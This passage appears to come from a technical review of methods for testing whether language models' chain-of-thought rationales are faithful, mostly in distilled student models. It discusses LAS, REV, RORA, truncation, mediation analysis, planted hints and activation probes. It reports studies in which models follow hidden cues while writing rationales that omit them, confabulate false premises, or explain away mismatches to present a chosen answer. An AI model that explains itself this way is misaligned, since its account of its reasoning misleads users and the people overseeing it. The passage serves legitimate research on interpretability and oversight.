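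Later distillation papers have used the name LAS without the correction. Wang and colleagues say they measure students' faithfulness with LAS, but the formula they print is the raw difference in the simulator's accuracy with and without the rationale. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) prints the same formula. Neither paper mentions grouping the rationales by leakage. In the example above, their formula would give 0.26, about twice the real LAS. The correction matters in distillation because rationales often end by stating a conclusion, as all the strawberry rationales from Wang and colleagues' teacher did.

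The score also depends on the simulator. Dai and colleagues used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as simulators and prompted them instead of training them. A student distilled in the standard way scored 40.8 with ChatGPT and 29.8 with GPT-4, although its answers and rationales were the same.

A simulator trained on the student's answers can also learn the student's shortcuts. If the strawberry student always answers "no" when "pain" appears near "enjoy", a trained simulator can learn this shortcut and predict the answer without the rationale. The rationale then adds nothing, and the score is rightly low. A simulator that wasn't trained on the student's answers hasn't learned the shortcut, so it may need the rationale to predict the same "no", and the student would get a better score for the same behaviour.

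### High scores for explanations written afterwards

A rationale can help a simulator without having helped the student. Hase and colleagues compared T5 models that explained themselves in four ways. The table gives LAS in percentage points:

| How the model explains | Can the explanation affect the answer? | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the question, as a separate task | No | −15.8 | −7.1 |
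| After seeing its own answer | No | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| From the question, and then uses the explanation to answer | Yes | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Once for every possible answer, and then chooses among them | Yes | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Human explanations, for comparison | | 4.3 | 14.7 |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. Neither kind of explanation could have influenced the answer, yet their scores on SNLI differ by 20 points. The only difference is that one model had its answer available when it generated the explanation. That model's SNLI score of 4.3 points matched the human score, although the 95 per cent interval extends about 4 points each way. It scored much lower than humans on CommonsenseQA, so a post-hoc explanation does not always score well.

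This is expected, because LAS detects whether the text points to the answer, and a writer who already knows the answer can easily produce such text. A faithful rationale can also score close to zero if the simulator already predicts the answer from the question. LAS is therefore better at showing that a rationale does not fit an answer than at showing that the rationale produced the answer.

Hase and two co-authors also took the simulator's role on 600 items. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with the simulator model's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their item-by-item LAS scores agreed less (0.29). They were also worse than the simulator model at predicting other models' answers. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not follow LAS at all. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, so readers may be rewarding the leakage that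 LAS is meant to correct for.

### Scores that resist leakage

Two later scores try to measure what a rationale adds beyond stating the answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with an empty one that merely joins the question and the answer into a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one evaluator to predict the answer from this sentence, $b$, and another to predict it from both $b$ and the rationale. The score for an item is

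$$\text{REV} = \log g(a \mid r, b) - \log g'(a \mid b)$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the probabilities the two evaluators give the answer. If adding the rationale raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is about 0.41. A score near zero means that the rationale adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means that it points away from the answer.

The weakness is that $b$ already contains the answer, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) observe in *RORA*. If an evaluator can read the answer off $b$, there is no uncertainty left for a good rationale to remove. Their own method, also called RORA, has three steps:

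1. They train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone and find the words it relies on most. Such a model is too weak to follow an argument, so these words probably leak the answer.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and leaves most of the rationale unchanged.
3. They train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using whatever differs between them.

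The RORA score is the average increase in the answer's log-probability when this evaluator sees the rationale, compared with an evaluator that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale lists facts, for example that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride them.

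| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human facts plus a statement of the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| A bare statement of the answer | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

LAS is undefined in two rows because every rationale leaks the answer, leaving no items in the non-leaking group. Where it is defined, it ranks an empty restatement above the human facts. REV gives its highest score to a bare statement of the answer. Only RORA ranks both sets of facts above both empty rationales, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes its score. On CommonsenseQA, where the answer options differ between questions, REV also ranks the rationales sensibly, but LAS still ranks a bare statement of the answer above a human explanation.

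These scores measure the content of a rationale better than LAS does, but they are no better at showing whether the student used it. Chen and colleagues compared a model that answered first with one that explained first, and REV was higher for the answer-first model on all four of their datasets. People who rated a sample of the rationales also preferred the answer-first ones. The comparison was not quite fair, because the explanation-first model had to pick the most likely of the listed answers, which weakened the link between its rationales and its answers. But the answer-first model's rationales cannot have influenced its answers, so a measure of dependence should have scored the explanation-first model higher.

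RORA is also limited as a test of faithfulness because Jiang and colleagues use it to measure how well a rationale supports the correct answer, rather than the answer the student gave. A false but faithful rationale, such as the one about strawberries at shoulder height, would therefore get a poor score.

### Damaging the student's rationale

The most direct test is to change the rationale and let the student answer again. Wang and colleagues randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's own rationale and measured how far accuracy fell. The student trained on human rationales lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so they concluded that it largely ignored its rationales. Students trained on a teacher's contrastive rationales lost more, as did students with counterfactual training.

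Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. If 6 answers in 100 go from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right and 8 from one wrong option to another, 19 answers have changed but accuracy has fallen by only 1 point. Counting changed answers would be a better test of whether answers depend on the explanation.

Random damage can also leave the useful part of a rationale intact. If an answer word appears twice and each token has a 50% chance of surviving, at least one copy remains 75% of the time. Wadhwa and colleagues found that 15 key words were enough to give their students the full benefit of training on rationales, so a few surviving words may be enough at test time too. A large fall in accuracy would also be ambiguous. The student has never seen such garbled text and may answer badly for that reason, whether or not it normally follows the argument.

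In the opposite test, Wang and colleagues replaced each student's rationale with one the teacher wrote after seeing the correct answer. The student trained on human rationales received a human one instead. Accuracy rose for every student, but least for this one, which supports the conclusion from the damaged rationales. However, a student can improve on this test just by copying an answer stated in the rationale.

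This may be largely because the human rationales were less consistent with the answers than the contrastive ones, which made them less useful to the student for predicting the answers.

Wang and colleagues also compared students of different sizes and found that larger students were more accurate, but their rationales helped a simulator less. They suggest that larger students are better at answering independently of the rationale. Part of the drop may come from how the score is calculated. If a simulator can predict 60 per cent of a student's answers from the question alone, the rationale can add at most 40 points. If a larger student's answers are more predictable and the simulator gets 80 per cent of them right from the question, the rationale can add at most 20 points, however much the student relies on it.

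### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made more careful edits to the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant. Their method applies to any model that reasons before it answers, though this one was not a distilled student. They took 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging about four sentences, and cut each one off before the first sentence and after every sentence. At each point they asked for an answer and checked whether it matched the one given after the full reasoning. They plotted the share of matches against the amount of reasoning kept and used the area above the curve as their score. A score of 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer.

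In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the assistant's reasoning to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The assistant originally multiplied the two and got 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the assistant calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The written number clearly affected the answer in this case.

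The last column of the table is calculated from their accuracy figures. Correct answers to the same question are identical, so the answers with and without reasoning can differ only if at least one is wrong. The sum of the two error rates is therefore the largest share of answers that could differ.

| Task | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Most answers that could differ |
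|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 | 100 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 | 100 |
| MMLU (examinations) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 | 61 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 | 63 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 | 78 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 | 34 |
| ARC, challenge set (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 | 22 |
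| ARC, easy set (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 | 8 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 per cent of the time on the last three tasks. On the easy ARC questions, few answers could have changed, because the assistant was right 96 per cent of the time with or without reasoning. This limit does not fully explain the low rates, because on OpenBookQA up to 34 per cent of answers could have changed and fewer than 10 per cent did.

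How much the answers depended on the written reasoning also did not simply follow how much it improved accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed that dependence. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, it lowered accuracy by nearly five points and still influenced the answers.

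Two further tests checked whether reasoning could help for reasons other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave no improvement, so the extra computation alone was not enough. Accuracy barely changed when another model paraphrased the reasoning, so the benefit did not depend on the exact wording.

In the test with added mistakes, an answer can also stay the same even when it depends on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80 per cent of the inserted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may have given the assistant no reason to change its answer. The assistant also wrote the rest of the reasoning after the mistake, so it could correct the mistake and reach the same answer.

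### Size, accuracy and reliance on the text

Lanham and colleagues used a simpler test to see whether model size matters. They checked how often each model in a family gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and treated frequent agreement as a sign that the reasoning was post hoc. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, agreement rose with model size and fell with difficulty. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a larger model may already predict the answer confidently and so rely less on the reasoning.

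Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this test on three families of open models. They first found a similar pattern with size, but some of the smallest models gave the same answer twice because they favoured one letter, such as "A", whatever the options were. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, measured how often a model chose the same letter again without reasoning, and divided the rate of agreement by this figure. The correction removed most of the weak models' apparent unfaithfulness, and differences in accuracy then accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the scores, up from 2.5 per cent.

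They concluded that the agreement rate is a poor measure of faithfulness, since it makes little sense to call a model's reasoning less faithful merely because the model is more accurate. The conclusion is sound, but the correction may exaggerate the correlation. The correction divides a model's score by how often the model repeats its letter after the options are shuffled. A model that knows the right answer picks it wherever it appears, so with four options it repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, and the division multiplies its score by four. A model that always answers "A" repeats its letter every time, so its score stays the same. The correction therefore raises the scores of accurate models relative to those of weak ones, regardless of how the models use their reasoning.

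The models in these experiments are several generations old, but Yamaguchi found a similar contrast between tasks in Qwen3-8B, where the rationale mattered much more in school mathematics than on commonsense questions.

In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of current reasoning models, which think at length before they write a visible explanation. They added misleading cues to mathematics questions, such as a remark that everyone else chose A, and counted how often the answer changed. They also looked for explanations that did not match the reasoning before them. In one example, the model worked out an answer that was not among the options, attributed the mismatch to a typing error or its own miscalculation, and then presented option A as the correct result.

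Larger models were generally more consistent on the cue test, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that they rely less on their reasoning. The same ability could explain both results, since a model that can solve a problem reliably is harder to mislead, whether by a remark in the question or by a mistake in its own rationale. Yang and colleagues also found that telling models to skip their reasoning or keep it short made every kind of inconsistency more common.

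### Separating the two paths

An edit to the rationale shows whether the written path from question to answer has any effect. It does not show how strong this path is compared with the direct one. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures both by changing the question and the rationale separately. Let $A(q, r)$ be the probability that the student answers "no" to question $q$ after rationale $r$, and let $r_q$ be the rationale that it writes for $q$. If $q'$ is a changed question, the effects are

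$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= A(q', r_{q'}) - A(q, r_q)\\
\text{indirect effect} &= A(q, r_{q'}) - A(q, r_q)\\
\text{direct effect} &= A(q', r_q) - A(q, r_q)
\end{aligned}$$

The indirect effect passes through the rationale, and the direct effect bypasses it. Suppose that $q$ asks about someone with back pain and $q'$ about someone with a strong back:

| Question | Rationale written for | Probability of "no" |
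|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Back pain | 0.90 |
| Strong back | Strong back | 0.10 |
| Back pain | Strong back | 0.70 |
| Strong back | Back pain | 0.25 |

The total effect is −0.80, the indirect effect −0.20 and the direct effect −0.65. This student's answer does depend on its rationale, but the question affects the answer more than three times as much directly as it does through the rationale. The direct and indirect effects do not add up exactly to the total because the effect of a rationale can depend on the question it accompanies.

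Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to twelve language models and found that they did not reliably use their intermediate steps when they answered. In *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used similar interventions to sort models by causal structure. They changed the instruction, which includes the question, and the reasoning separately, and checked which of the two affected the answer:

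| Structure | Changing the reasoning affects the answer | Changing the instruction affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

In a causal chain, the question influences the answer only through the written reasoning. In a common-cause structure, the question produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning does not affect the answer. A student model that takes a reasoning shortcut on every question has this second structure.

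Sorting students by label groups very different ones under "full connection". That group includes the student in the numerical example, and would also include one with an indirect effect of −0.70 and a direct effect of −0.10. The label also describes an average over a whole dataset, which can hide differences between questions. Reporting the size of each effect for each kind of question is more useful than the label.

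Mediation analysis also requires pairing questions with rationales that never accompany them in normal use, such as a question about a strong back with a rationale about back pain. The mismatch may make a student model rely more on the question, which would make the direct path from question to answer look stronger than it usually is.

### Does the student know the answer?

The main objection to all these edits is that a model can have a good reason to ignore a damaged rationale. Suppose a student knows that a refrigerator keeps mushrooms fresh. If someone changes its rationale to say that mushrooms keep best in a hot car, it should still answer "refrigerator". A student that chooses "refrigerator" whenever a question mentions food would give the same answer. The edit cannot distinguish these two students, because neither needs the rationale.

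If a student answers from memory, its rationale is still unfaithful, because the written argument did not produce the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. But the objection matters to a charge of shortcut learning, because answering from knowledge will usually work on new questions, while a spurious correlation will fail when the pattern changes. A post-hoc explanation may also mention the same facts that the model used internally, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, and be accurate in that sense.

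Wang and colleagues interpret the 1.1-point loss on CommonsenseQA as showing that the student had learned a spurious correlation. The loss does not prove this, because the student had three billion parameters and may have learned many everyday facts before distillation. When Branco and colleagues hid the questions in that dataset, they found almost no clues in the answer options. There may still be associations between questions and answers, but damaging the rationale cannot reveal them.

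To separate knowledge from a spurious cue, a researcher has to change the question as well. Consider the question "Would someone whose back pain has gone enjoy picking strawberries?" The words "pain" and "enjoy" are still there, but the reason for answering "no" is not. The table shows what three idealised students would do:

| Test | Follows its rationale | Knows the answer | Follows a word association |
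|---|---|---|---|
| Put a mistake in the rationale | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Reword the question to remove the cue but keep the meaning | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer may change |
| Keep the cue but change the facts so that another answer is right | Answer changes if the new rationale is right | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Ask about something invented and supply the facts only in the rationale | Answer follows the facts | Student has to guess | Answer follows the cue |

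The second and third tests distinguish a student that answers from knowledge from one that answers from the cue, and the first and last distinguish both from a student that uses the rationale. Real students will mix these strategies, so it takes several tests to tell them apart. Ludan and colleagues did part of this with cues they had planted, so they knew what to look for. With natural data the relevant cue may be unknown, and a student that passes a test for one word association may still rely on another.

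Testing a model on other datasets is a rougher way to tell reasoning from shortcuts, because a cue learned from the training data should often fail there. Dai and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on difficult reasoning questions, using either answers alone or ChatGPT's rationales followed by the answers. Rationales helped on questions like those in training, raising accuracy from 51.5 to 54.2 per cent. On all four out-of-domain question sets, however, the student trained only on answers did better, by between 4.5 and 12 points.

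They blame the spurious correlations that the rationale-writing student learned. But the student trained on answers alone was at least as free to learn such correlations, and it did better where those correlations should have failed. It must therefore also have learned something that works more widely. On the easy ARC questions, the model scored about 25 per cent before training, roughly the level of chance, and 71.6 per cent after training on answers to quite different questions. It probably knew much of the science already and learned how to give its answer in the required form. A model that answers directly, without writing an explanation, can therefore be using real knowledge as well as shortcuts.

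Dai and colleagues also compared the answers students gave immediately, without a rationale, with the answers they gave after reasoning. On one out-of-domain set, when the standard student's immediate answer was wrong, its answer after reasoning was also wrong 79.7 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a preset answer interferes with the reasoning. Hard questions could produce the same figure, since a student will often get them wrong both ways even if its immediate answer doesn't affect its reasoning. In the same test, when the student's immediate answer was right, its answer after reasoning was also right only 47.5 per cent of the time. This figure would be 100 per cent if the student always repeated its immediate answer.

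Bentham and colleagues propose an experiment that would address the objection more directly. A researcher would use methods for locating and editing facts inside a model to change the parameters associated with each step of a rationale, then ask for an answer without any written reasoning. If the model had used the stated facts internally, this should harm its answer more than changing random parameters would. Editing facts about bending should have little effect on a student that only associates "pain" with "no".

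Until such methods are reliable, it helps to use questions whose answers the student cannot have already learned. Arithmetic with random numbers and questions about invented people and places come close. Researchers can also restrict an editing test to questions that the student gets wrong without a rationale. This removes most cases in which knowledge could explain a stable answer, but the result then applies only to harder questions and excludes the easy ones, where a shortcut and real knowledge lead to the same answer.

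## Testing whether the answer was settled before the explanation

Editing a rationale can show that a student's answer did not depend on it, but not when the answer was settled. The strawberry student's "no" might be settled once it has read the question, while it writes about bending, or only at the end. To look for that moment, researchers have planted a cue in the question that favours one answer, asked for the answer at different points in the rationale, or read the answer from the model's internal activity before it writes anything.

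### Planting a cue

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a test that uses a planted hint in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful rationale should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues found that models could follow a hint and write a convincing rationale that left it out. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), those models disclosed their use of the hint in less than 20 per cent of samples.

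In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) included distilled students in the comparison. They used two cues that pointed to a random option, X. One was a sentence after the question saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was X, and the other was a block of metadata before the question with an answer field that pointed to X. When a model switched to X, they had GPT-4.1 judge whether the rationale acknowledged using the cue. For the professor cue, the rationale had to give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, not just mention the professor.

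Some switches happen by chance, so the score corrects for them. Suppose a model switches to the cued option on 50 questions, 10 of those switches are random, and the model acknowledges the cue on 12 of the 50. The raw share of switches with an acknowledgment is 12/50, or 0.24. Dividing this by 0.8, the share of switches not due to chance, gives a score of 0.30.

| Model | Kind | CommonsenseQA, professor | CommonsenseQA, metadata | GPQA (science), professor | GPQA (science), metadata |
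|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
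| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The distilled models were trained on the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. They acknowledged the professor about as often as the full reasoning models did, but the two smaller distilled models almost never acknowledged the metadata. The instruction-tuned models rarely acknowledged either.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) discusses reward models as a possible cause. Developers usually train ordinary chat models with a reward model, which scores the whole response by what people prefer. A response that admits a hint changed the answer may score badly, which would teach the model to leave the admission out. R1's training mostly rewarded correct answers by fixed rules and did not grade the reasoning in this way. Lewis-Lim and colleagues add that the R1 students had no later training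 on human preferences either. The table fits this explanation but does not test it, because the models also differ in other ways, such as the length of their rationales, and a longer rationale has more room to mention a cue.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) planted hints in prompts to three open models of four to eight billion parameters. In the most effective version, the prompt made it look as if the model had already chosen option A, then asked it to explain its reasoning. A model that would normally reason before answering now had to explain an answer already in place, and it often defended a choice it would not otherwise have made. A hint in metadata was the least effective. The models switched to the hinted answer more often on CommonsenseQA than on algebra problems, perhaps because a calculation can contradict a hint more clearly than common sense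 can.

An unmentioned cue may not be a correlation that the student learned from a dataset. The professor's opinion is in the prompt, and a model may follow it because it defers to experts. An answer field in the metadata may even be good evidence. The link between "pain", "enjoy" and "no", however, is in the student's parameters, and the prompt doesn't state it. Whether a student defers to professors therefore doesn't show whether it answers by word association. Ludan and colleagues planted the cue in the training data, which is closer to the distilled student's situation.

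### Following the answer through the rationale

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also split each rationale into steps and asked the model for an answer after every step. If the steps are $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and the model's final answer is $a$, they recorded

$$c_i = P(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_i), \qquad i = 0, \dots, N$$

The first value, $c_0$, is the model's confidence in its eventual answer before any reasoning. Confidence that starts high and stays flat suggests that the answer was settled from the start, while rising confidence suggests that the reasoning led to it. Lanham and colleagues had earlier cut reasoning short in a similar way, but they recorded only whether the answer matched the final one, which would miss a gradual change in confidence.

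The questions covered common sense, law school admission tests, short mystery stories and graduate-level science. On average, the distilled students changed their first answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for instruction-tuned models and 24 per cent for full reasoning models. The students' confidence usually rose during the rationale, often steeply at the last step. The instruction-tuned models' confidence stayed mostly flat, except on hard science questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled students depend heavily on their reasoning, while instruction-tuned models often use it to justify an answer they already have.

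This would be good news about distillation, but the students' first answers were strangely bad. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without a rationale and then with one:

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | Law test, reading | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 87, 86 | 69, 78 | 87, 82 | 36, 47 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 85, 84 | 71, 78 | 86, 89 | 42, 63 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19, 86 | 47, 78 | 86, 86 | 38, 61 |
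| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20, 66 | 48, 59 | 17, 62 | 23, 60 |

On CommonsenseQA, the larger student scored 19 per cent without a rationale, about chance, while an instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 87 per cent. The student probably could not produce a sensible answer when the researchers cut off the reasoning it had learned always to write. It is unlikely to have lacked the knowledge, since it scored 86 per cent on the reading questions without a rationale.

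The students' first answers were right no more often than chance, which partly explains why so many of them changed. A first answer picked at random from five options will differ from the final answer 80 per cent of the time, whatever the rationale does. The students' average uncertainty on CommonsenseQA was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means equal confidence in every option, so they did favour some options. A preference for one letter would produce both this uneven confidence and the chance-level accuracy, as it did in some of the small models that Bentham and colleagues tested. The students may therefore have had a usable answer in some internal form that a forced early reply did not reveal.

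The steep rise at the last step also has two interpretations. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take it as a sign that the student needed the whole rationale. But a rationale tends to state its conclusion in the last step, and a model becomes more confident in an answer once that answer appears in the text it is given.

When prompts contained planted cues, rationales that concealed the cue often moved the two smaller students towards the cued answer step by step. The full reasoning models had high confidence in the cued answer throughout, even when the rationale openly acknowledged the cue. So a rationale can help to produce an answer while hiding what prompted it, or disclose the real cause without contributing to the answer. The forced early replies weaken the evidence for the first possibility, because a student whose first answers are near chance will show rising confidence in almost any final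 answer.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where that belief was weak. This is another reason not to treat an unchanged answer as proof of an unfaithful rationale.

### Reading the answer before the rationale

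Forcing a reply is a poor way to find out what a model has already computed, so some researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations just before the rationale begins, those activations already contained information about the answer.

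Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. They used four kinds of yes/no question, with 500 examples of each to build the probe and 500 to test it. Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe used the activations at that final colon.

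To build the probe, they let the model reason and answer, then sorted the training questions by its answer. They averaged the activations for the "yes" questions and for the "no" questions, and subtracted one from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result $w$ is a direction in activation space. The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between the question's activations and $w$, and a high score predicts "yes". Because the answer options were shuffled between A and B, the probe could not succeed by detecting a preferred letter.

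Cox and colleagues measured success by AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range across the five models. Its last two columns show how often the answer changed when they replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis or with misleading reasoning.

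| Task | Example | AUC before reasoning | Changed, reasoning deleted (%) | Changed, reasoning misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | A man uses an iPhone at Iwo Jima | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social judgement | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | Could the footballer Kylian Mbappé go in "studs up"? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
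| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

Outside logical deduction, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 in all but one of fifteen combinations of model and task. On anachronisms, the smallest Qwen model was right only 67 per cent of the time after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. The probe therefore apparently predicted many of the model's mistakes, which it could not have done by detecting only which answer was correct.

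A probe may be able to predict an answer that the model has not yet decided on. Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes pick up general concepts, such as "impossible", from which the answer follows. A question about an iPhone in 1945 might activate that concept as soon as the model processes it. Cox and colleagues did not report how well a classifier could predict the answers from the words of the question alone, so some of the AUC could reflect obvious features of the questions, such as the word "iPhone", even if the model had not drawn any conclusion from them.

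On logical deduction, Cox and colleagues argue that the probe did worse because the models work out the answer during the reasoning. The comparison between tasks supports this, since reasoning improved accuracy most on that one. The comparison between models does not:

| Model, on logical deduction | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUC before reasoning | Changed, reasoning deleted (%) |
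|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4 | 62.2 | 0.688 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.2 | 67.6 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.4 | 83.2 | 0.690 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.4 | 88.6 | 0.778 | 10 |

The larger Gemma model gained the most from reasoning, and its answers were the easiest to predict before the reasoning began. The smaller one gained nothing from reasoning and kept 98 per cent of its answers without it, yet its answers were the hardest to predict beforehand. A low AUC therefore did not mean that the answer came from the reasoning text.

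This could happen in several ways. The answer may be present early in a form that a simple probe misses, or the model may favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. The model may also compute its answer at the end, directly from the question, ignoring the rationale. This last possibility matters for distilled students because a shortcut can operate after the rationale is written. The strawberry student could write about bending before it has settled on an answer, then answer "no" based on "pain" and "enjoy" in the question, in which case a probe placed before the rationale would find no answer.

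### Pushing the answer and watching the explanation

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the model's activations at every token after the prompt:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes", and a negative one towards "no". They took questions that the model had answered correctly, pushed it towards the wrong answer, and increased the strength from 2 to 20, stopping early if the output became unreadable. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$. The share of answers changed by random pushes levelled off at around 50 per cent, as expected if the model had become too damaged to reason and was guessing between "yes" and "no". Pushing along $w$ changed more answers than random pushes did, most clearly in the two largest models, which withstood random pushes well.

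The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. When asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, a model pushed towards "yes" wrote that Messi is a basketball player, then called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when the premises are false but the conclusion would follow from them. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

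These two patterns suggest different routes to the answer. Confabulation could mean that the push changed the reasoning, which then produced the answer. When the reasoning is sound but the conclusion contradicts it, something other than the written argument must have changed the answer. However, the push also acted on the answer's own tokens, so it may simply have forced the word "yes" at the end. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and propose stopping the push just before the answer.

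Interventions strong enough to change an answer often damaged the reasoning as well. GPT-5-mini classified the altered responses, and Cox and colleagues had it classify a random sample of 200 a second time. In the first classification of that sample, 108 responses had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Another 47 were confabulations, in which false premises supported the conclusion, and 40 had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. The remaining 5 were classified as sound. GPT-5-mini gave 81.5 per cent of the responses the same label the second time.

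### Why deleting and misleading give different results

Deleting the reasoning changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed many more, including over half of every model's answers on anachronisms. GPT-5 wrote the misleading versions by making small edits to each model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

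The toy model of a student with two contributions to its answer shows how both results can be true. Let the question contribute $u = 2$ to the log-odds of "yes", and let the rationale contribute $v = 3$ in whichever direction it argues:

| Rationale | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, which supports "yes" | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.99 |
| Deleted | 2 | 0.88 |
| Misleading, supports "no" | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.27 |

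Deleting the rationale leaves "yes" as the likelier answer, because "yes" was already likelier from the question alone. Reversing the rationale makes "no" likelier. A researcher who only deleted the rationale would conclude that it had no effect, although in this example it influences the answer more than the question does. In normal use, the rationale doesn't change the answer because it supports the same one as the question.

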